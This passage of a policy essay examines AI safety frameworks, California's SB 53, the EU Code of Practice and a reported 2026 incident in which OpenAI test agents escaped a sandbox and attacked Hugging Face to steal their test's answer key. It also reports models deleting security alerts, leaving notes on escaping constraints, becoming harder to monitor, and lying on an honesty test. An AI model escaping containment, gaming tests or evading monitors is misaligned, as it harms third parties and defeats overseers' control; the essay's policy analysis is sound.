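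The wording matters because OpenAI had disclosed the state of its safeguards. It had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so the system reviewed a model's actions afterwards and could not stop them. OpenAI wrote that this did not protect against harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it must show that its protections are sufficient. If the High rating alone triggered the requirement, OpenAI had come close to admitting that it fell short. It could still have argued that its internal use was not "large-scale", since the card does not say how many employees used the model.

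If autonomy were also a condition of the requirement, the case would depend on evidence that only OpenAI has, such as its proxy test results and its advisory group's reasoning. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. The framework requires the company to document the group's decisions and reasons internally, but not to publish them. The attorney general, unlike a nonprofit, could demand such records in an investigation.

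The argument resumed that summer, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### A second framework, written for the law

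On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published another safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company designates it as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework required by the European Union's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

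| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| Purpose | To set out OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law | To explain how OpenAI meets its legal obligations |
| Harm it is concerned with | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
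| Main categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, except for manipulation |

The new framework would complicate another complaint like the first. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding. Since May, OpenAI has pointed to the new document as its framework under SB 53. It also writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", so a prosecutor could argue that both count under SB 53. OpenAI could probably answer that the Preparedness Framework is now voluntary.

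Only the newer framework treats loss of control as a category of its own. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 the company split up its "Model Autonomy" category. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, but long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown moved to a list of "research categories", because OpenAI thought its account of how they could cause severe harm was not yet mature. The list also includes deliberate underperformance in tests and undermining safeguards. None of the research categories has a High or Critical threshold, although each is part of what people usually mean by losing control of an AI system.

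OpenAI had less freedom to leave loss of control out of a document written for regulators. California law includes a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's definition of loss of control repeats much of the state's wording. The law therefore led OpenAI to describe tiers for a risk that had none in its own framework. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially.

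### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint concerned three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards gave a risk tier in any of the four categories.

According to Fortune, OpenAI committed to assess each new model in the four categories and assign it a tier in each, but the framework's wording is softer. OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says it documents its assessment results in a report, which it equates with the transparency report California requires, and publishes "details" in system cards or elsewhere. It never explicitly promises to publish a tier for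 each model.

For two of the categories, readers can mostly infer the missing tiers from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ratings. Tier 2 for cyber offence closely follows the framework's definition of High, and Tier 3 repeats its definition of Critical almost word for word. The tiers for biological and chemical weapons correspond in the same way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level, so a reader can infer that it belongs in Tier 3. For loss of control, there is no such rating from which to infer a tier.

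| Tier | Loss of control, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

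OpenAI did publish evidence that bears on these tiers. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the Astra card reports a substantial decline in "chain-of-thought monitorability". A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and monitorability is how well people or other programs can detect bad behaviour by reading it. A decline does not by itself put Astra in Tier 2 or Tier 3, because staff may have other ways of watching the model. But a finding like this should lead to a stated conclusion about the tier, and OpenAI did not publish one.

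The complaint is therefore strongest on loss of control. OpenAI can point to the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" and to the exploratory status of the tiers. But it also states in the framework, without either qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. So even if OpenAI did not have to publish a tier, it probably had to publish some conclusion about this risk. A court might have to decide whether findings about a model's behaviour, without an overall judgement, are enough.

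OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". By this account, the newer framework mainly describes work done under the Preparedness Framework. In its response, OpenAI did not explain why the tiers are missing, or how a framework without a loss-of-control category could supply the missing assessment. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

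### What the state and OpenAI have done since

In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI safety and transparency, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No finding on either complaint appears to be public as of early December 2026. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack does not by itself show that the Midas Project was right about the two frameworks. If a court counted each of the three releases in the second complaint as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

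OpenAI has not yet published the clearer wording it promised in February. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but no new version appears to be public. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and described the safeguards in the same announcement. Outsiders can point out that the update did not come first, but they can hardly call this a broken promise, since OpenAI had stated only an expectation.

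The company has published more about its general practice. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It gave initial guidelines and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has a section on testing alignment and monitoring behaviour during internal deployment, the subject of the first complaint. Neither paper revises the two frameworks that the Midas Project used.

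### Why specific promises may become rarer

An earlier case on Watchtower shows that a watchdog can easily check a precise promise. According to Gallagher, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. California could not fine xAI for breaking its own framework because SB 53 was not yet in force.

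In OpenAI's case the law was in force, and the Midas Project could compare a definite promise with a detailed report. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended especially on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures that its monitoring was inadequate for a Safeguards Report, that it had no robust test for autonomy, and that its own framework was ambiguous. If OpenAI had written only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. The law could therefore discourage candour in system cards as well as precision in frameworks, although false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk carry their own penalties.

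Vague wording would also help a company argue in court that it claimed compliance in good faith, which is a defence under SB 53 if the claim was also reasonable.

OpenAI's two frameworks are consistent with this incentive. In the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach, it says it will "require" particular safeguards and, at the Critical level, "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones. In the later framework, written to comply with the law, it says it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and "may solicit" outside expertise. The later framework also contains firm commitments, including one not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. The language may be softer simply because the document was meant to cover the legal minimum, and nothing public shows that the February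 complaint influenced it.

The older framework is not especially strict either. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework's wording demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation practices. One clause lets OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, make every final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The board can reverse such a decision but is not required to. The framework leaves OpenAI a great deal of discretion, but the Midas Project found a promise in it that can be tested.

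Gallagher sees the same incentive in Anthropic's separate compliance document for California, which she says defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, so compulsory audits would achieve little if companies continued to write their own standards.

Gallagher would model a solution on financial accounting, where a specialist board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, under which governments would set the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher quotes, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes no standards, because the technology changes so fast. Gallagher agrees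 that policymakers should not write the technical details, but she does not want the companies to write them either. An independent standards body would avoid both problems, but it could not have settled the first complaint quickly, because it would first have needed a reliable test of long-range autonomy.

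## The Hugging Face attack: what published documents did not show about internal testing

OpenAI's February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex did not show whether the model could carry out a long cyberattack without human direction. Five months later, newer OpenAI models carried out such an attack against a real company during an internal test.

### The attack, and who noticed it

In July 2026 OpenAI's staff were measuring how well AI agents could hack. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The staff had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's products, and the test environment was supposed to have no route to the internet. The agents found a software flaw, escaped, and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa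 Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states, the agents were trying to steal the answer key to their test. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of California's lawsuit, puts the number of attacking agents at about 700.

Hugging Face staff detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, and OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial* dates Hugging Face's public disclosure to 16 July. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

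More detail came slowly. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July the company promised a technical report but gave no date. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, to which OpenAI had contributed. OpenAI's own addition that day was an update of seven bullet points, according to Fortune.

OpenAI later published a technical report of more than 30 pages, in which it acknowledges that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. It also promises to monitor its research systems more closely and to respond to incidents in a more centralised way.

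### What a careful reader could have known beforehand

Before the attack, OpenAI had described how it monitored internal coding agents for signs of misalignment and which teams dealt with problems, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) noted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Readers could also learn from the February card that OpenAI reviewed its employees' use of such models only afterwards, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had deleted security alerts in a test. A careful reader could have suspected from these facts that an OpenAI agent might do damage before anyone at the company noticed.

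These accounts mainly concerned models that employees used for their work. Staff treat a model under test differently, and may deliberately switch off its safeguards to find out the most it can do. An outsider could not tell from these accounts whether monitors also watched the tests, whether anyone had checked that the test environment was sealed, or how quickly staff would respond to an alarm.

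OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was of limited help because it mostly matches safeguards to how dangerous a model turns out to be. Staff learn this by testing the model, so they may run the riskiest test before the framework requires any special protection.

Some warning signs became public only after the attack, in press reports that the attorneys general cited. An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Monitoring systems had sometimes been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI also ran so many evaluations at once, producing so much data, that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. An outsider would have learned more about the risk of an escape from any of these facts than from a score on a hacking test.

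California's government may have known slightly more than the public, because SB 53 requires developers to give it confidential summaries of internal risk. Outsiders cannot check whether those summaries mentioned the tests.

### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On 3 August the 15 attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of any earlier intrusion by its models and any complaints about the safety of its tests. They demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it was able to run them responsibly.

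The request to stop testing conflicts with safety frameworks, because a developer that never tests for hacking ability cannot know when a model has crossed the framework's cyber threshold. However, the attorneys general did not rule out resuming such tests under better control.

They took their facts from press reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's notice about the attack. They cited none of OpenAI's system cards or safety frameworks, from which they would have learned little about what went wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but one of the two models was still unreleased.

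### California's investigation and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI had by then paused training of its most capable models. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, the company announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

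Eight other states, six of which had signed the August letter, sued OpenAI first, on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, which the company settled in August.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the charge that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people. *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, compares the case with the other states' suits, most of which treat the escapes mainly as something OpenAI hid from ChatGPT's users. In California's case, the victims are the owners of the systems the agents attacked and the public at large.

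### Which laws the complaint uses

The lawsuit relies on two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's public nuisance law lets the attorney general ask a court to end a harm to a whole community, such as pollution from a factory.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not appear to invoke SB 53. Its caption cites only the two older laws, and Vinyas's list of the legal grounds includes no claim under SB 53. The Midas Project's separate complaints do rely on SB 53.

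SB 53 would probably have been a poor fit. It generally requires a developer to report a loss of control only if someone is hurt or dies, and these agents attacked computers. To show that OpenAI had broken its own framework, the state would have had to point to a definite commitment, but OpenAI's framework for California relies heavily on words like "appropriate". The older laws also offer remedies beyond the penalties that SB 53 provides for, and the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money and give up profits as well.

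The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be about $88 million.

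### The assurances that California calls misleading

The charge of deception depends on what OpenAI had told the public. In the opening paragraphs of the complaint, the state's lawyers paraphrase OpenAI's assurances rather than quote them. They write that OpenAI assured people that it ran experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", that it monitored its models robustly, and that its sandboxes (sealed test environments) were strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and causing damage.

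The words about constant oversight are the state's, so OpenAI's exact wording will matter. "We monitor our models" is a much weaker promise than constant oversight of every test. A court would have to decide what a reasonable customer understood from OpenAI's statements.

According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous, robust monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. If the state can use that framework to prove deception, calling a safety framework voluntary does not protect a company that fails to follow it.

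### Eighty losses of control, and a disputed subpoena

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not define a loss of control or give the number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control in a few hundred tests would be a far worse record than 80 in a million. Some were clearly serious. In one attack, the complaint alleges, a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

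The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even an official with legal power to demand internal records had received little more than the public could find. Vinyas argues that such conduct would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements about the importance of transparency.

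OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

A separate lawsuit offers some support for the first point. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits brought against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, describes incidents at more than one developer. One was a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly submitted to the Philadelphia police. But incidents at other companies cannot show that OpenAI's public assurances were accurate.

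No ruling on California's claims appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the evidence for them varies.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agreed |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | California, citing OpenAI's own account | Apparently agreed |
| OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the attack | OpenAI | Stated in its technical report |
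| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times in testing | California, citing what OpenAI told its officials | Known only from the state's account |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks | California | Allegation |
| OpenAI's public assurances were misleading | California | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | California | Allegation; OpenAI says it cooperated |

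The case may also take too long to affect the models that prompted it. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the case would matter in time unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a court order issued before trial.

### Why better release documents would not have been enough

When the attack happened, OpenAI did not yet have to publish a system card or transparency report for the unreleased model. A card published later could describe the attack but would come too late to warn Hugging Face. The period before release may also be the riskiest, because staff sometimes run their most capable models with safeguards off while few outsiders know those models exist.

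More frequent publication would not have solved the problem either, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Even if OpenAI had promised to announce every escape within an hour, Hugging Face would still have found out first. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it.

Honest reports can even make the less watchful company look safer. Suppose Tarn and a rival each have eight agent escapes during testing in a year, but Tarn's monitors catch two and the rival's catch seven. If both companies publish everything they found, Tarn appears to have the better record. OpenAI's figure of over 80 is similarly hard to interpret because it could reflect weak containment, a thorough search after the attack, or both.

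OpenAI probably could have noticed the attack sooner. It had a reason to stop its classifiers from blocking the model, because a test cannot measure what a model can do if software stops it halfway. But classifiers can in principle raise an alarm without blocking anything, and OpenAI has since concluded that its production guardrails would have recognised the attack.

### What developers could disclose about internal deployment

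Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposals in April 2026, three months before the attack. They observe that existing rules require some reporting on internal use but do not specify what the reports should contain. Their proposals cover models that do "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research, producing training data, running evaluations or maintaining core systems. This includes publicly released models, which may have far more access inside the company than outside it.

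| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their scores on tests of AI research | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up their own work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Rivals copy working methods; the company attracts bad publicity |
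| Safety mitigations | How staff monitor the models; how they have tried to defeat their own monitors | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how staff respond to worrying behaviour | Weak procedures embarrass the company; rivals use them to excuse their own |

Four items come first on their list because they offer a large benefit for little burden. A developer should say which worrying behaviours it monitors and what it plans to do about them, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, and what safeguards are in place. It should also say what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how those reviews are done.

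For most of the risks, Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. A company could also withhold sensitive facts, such as which family a new model belongs to, until after the model's release. This would protect secrets but leave the public with fewer facts to check. They accept that confidentiality cannot remove every risk to a company, since a regulator may still find its practices inadequate. They also warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, for fear of having to disclose what they find.

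The proposal calls for regular reports rather than a new section in system cards, because a report tied to a release may omit internal work that did not contribute to that model. A developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use of AI changed significantly. The second trigger relies on the company to notice a change and judge whether it is significant, and frequent changes could tempt staff to rush reports.

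This schedule would deal with much of the timing problem, but the proposals might still have missed the Hugging Face attack. Their definition of privileged work covers a model that runs an evaluation, but the agents in July were the ones OpenAI was evaluating. None of the suggested questions covers how a developer isolates a model under test, or whether monitors stay on when staff remove other safeguards. A full answer on monitoring might have covered this, but a developer could also have answered only for the models its employees use.

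Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written claim can be used against them later. California's lawsuit gives that argument some support, because the state is now using OpenAI's assurances against the company. The threat of a lawsuit does little, however, to get an escape reported if the company has not noticed it.

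### OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring

In August 2026, the month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for such monitoring. A rule requiring it would address the July failure more directly than another published document would.

If the law made companies, rather than the state, monitor their models, officials would still depend on the company or the victims to tell them about an escape, unless the law also required companies to report serious alarms. The law would also need to assign someone to check that the monitors are switched on, because systems were reportedly disconnected in OpenAI's earlier tests.

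The main objection is that the rule would burden OpenAI's smaller rivals. OpenAI already planned to expand its own monitoring after the attack, so a legal duty might cost it little more. A smaller developer would have to build the software and hire people to respond to alarms at any hour. If this cost $25 million a year, it would take 5% of a company's revenue of $500 million, but only 0.1% of a revenue of $25 billion. The rule could therefore give OpenAI a commercial advantage while also making its tests safer.

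Companies that run fewer agents would pay less of some of these costs, which would help smaller developers. California could also limit the duty to companies above SB 53's existing threshold of $500 million in revenue. That would exempt the smallest rivals, but also any small company whose agents were as capable of breaking out of a test as a larger company's.

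## The European Code of Practice: detailed reports for the regulator, summaries for the public

The main safety documents that California requires are public, and state officials receive only a few confidential additions. Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice instead agree to send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, and the public gets a summary at most. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for such models.

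### The duties in the AI Act

The act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the material it used for training.

The act places further duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models' abilities could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattacks.

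These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, is one of these models.

The act gives little detail on how a company should carry out these duties. The Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Thirteen independent experts drafted its three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, and the longest, on safety and security, is only for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the act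 by other means.

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter and, according to Outlook Business, considers the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

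Meta refused to sign at all. According to Euronews (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the European Commission's list of signatories. All these companies have the same duties under the act as the signatories, but they have not committed to giving the AI Office the reports the code requires, by the code's deadlines.

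### What a signatory promises the AI Office

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts by requiring a safety framework. The code sets some conditions for this framework, whereas California lets companies decide how demanding theirs are. A signatory must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It must estimate when its models will reach a higher tier than they have so far. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

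Signatories promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, but it must justify that test and leave a safety margin. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the company's final approval.

The second document is the Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. It must contain, among other things:

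- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail
- all test results relevant to the risks, with an account of how staff ran and scored each test
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside testers, or the reasons for not using any
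- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random samples are probably the most useful item for a sceptical reader, because they may show behaviour that isn't visible in the scores or in the examples that staff pick for a system card to illustrate their point. The AI Office can ask for more of them. The rule on test results could also fill gaps in system cards. If the TerminalBench results missing from the GPT-5.3-Codex card were relevant to a systemic risk, OpenAI should have given them to the AI Office.

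A signatory must update the report when something seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident. If the cause is a change the company makes to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when a stronger model is due within a month. Each update to a report or to the framework needs a changelog that explains how and why the document changed. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions omit many changes, but the AI Office holds both full versions and can compare them.

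### What the public is promised

In one paragraph of the code, signatories commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safeguards, but it need not include test scores, samples or the names of outside testers. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not mention the changelog. A signatory need not publish a summary for a model that counts as no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe.

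Suppose that Tarn, the invented company with the coding assistant, has signed the code and is about to train a model called Wren.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office sees | What Tarn must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Tarn notifies the Commission that Wren will pass the computing threshold | The notification | Nothing |
| 31 May | Tarn approves its framework, on the last day allowed | The full framework, within five business days | A summary if "necessary", with no deadline |
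| 1 September | Wren goes on sale | The full Model Report | A summary of the training data; a summary of the report if "necessary", with no deadline |
| 20 October | Tarn learns that a Wren agent has broken into another company's network | A first incident report by 25 October, then updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | Nothing under the code |
| 15 November | Tarn releases a retrained Wren | The updated report and its changelog, within five business days of Tarn's approving them | An updated summary if "necessary" |

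Tarn's staff write in the Model Report that Wren completed 14 of 20 simulated attacks. In one of the random samples, Wren deletes a security log, so an official asks for 200 more samples. In the public summary, Tarn writes only that Wren's hacking ability has improved and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The graduate student who once caught Tarn testing a model after its release could not do so from this summary, because Tarn does not have to include the test dates.

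If Tarn is not ready on 1 September, it can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided that the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and that it sends its main argument about the risks without delay. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release. The code would have allowed a delay almost as long, but the regulator would have had Google's reasons for the release in the meantime.

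Companies that also fall under California's law must publish a transparency report by the day they release a model, so the public may learn more about Wren from Tarn's Californian documents than from its European ones.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

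The office has few people to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the unit responsible at 36, a figure from the press rather than the Commission. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, according to the European Commission, and can alert it to a suspected risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

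The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission asked how providers protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing, and monitor models after release. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

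OpenAI and Anthropic have had closer attention after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

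The code already gives a less readable chain of thought as an example of what a Model Report should cover. The Commission may have been checking what the companies had written, or the reports may not have contained the answer. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they have not seen the reports.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the two cases as investigations. No fine, recall or finding of a breach appears to have been made public as of early December 2026.

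### When the confidential channel stayed empty

The European arrangement works only if companies send the regulator the information it needs. Under the code, OpenAI should have reported a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

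The Commission has also confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI might therefore argue that it had no duty to file.

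It is also uncertain whether the act covers models still in testing. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But the Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus. He points out that the act regulates products and that many of its rules depend on a company placing something on the market.

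*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report future attacks. The Hugging Face attack may be one of the easier cases, because one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship product. The Model Report would not cover later incidents, since it is due only when a model goes on the market. Signatories of the code have promised to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so the code may cover more incidents than the act, but it is voluntary.

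### How much should be public

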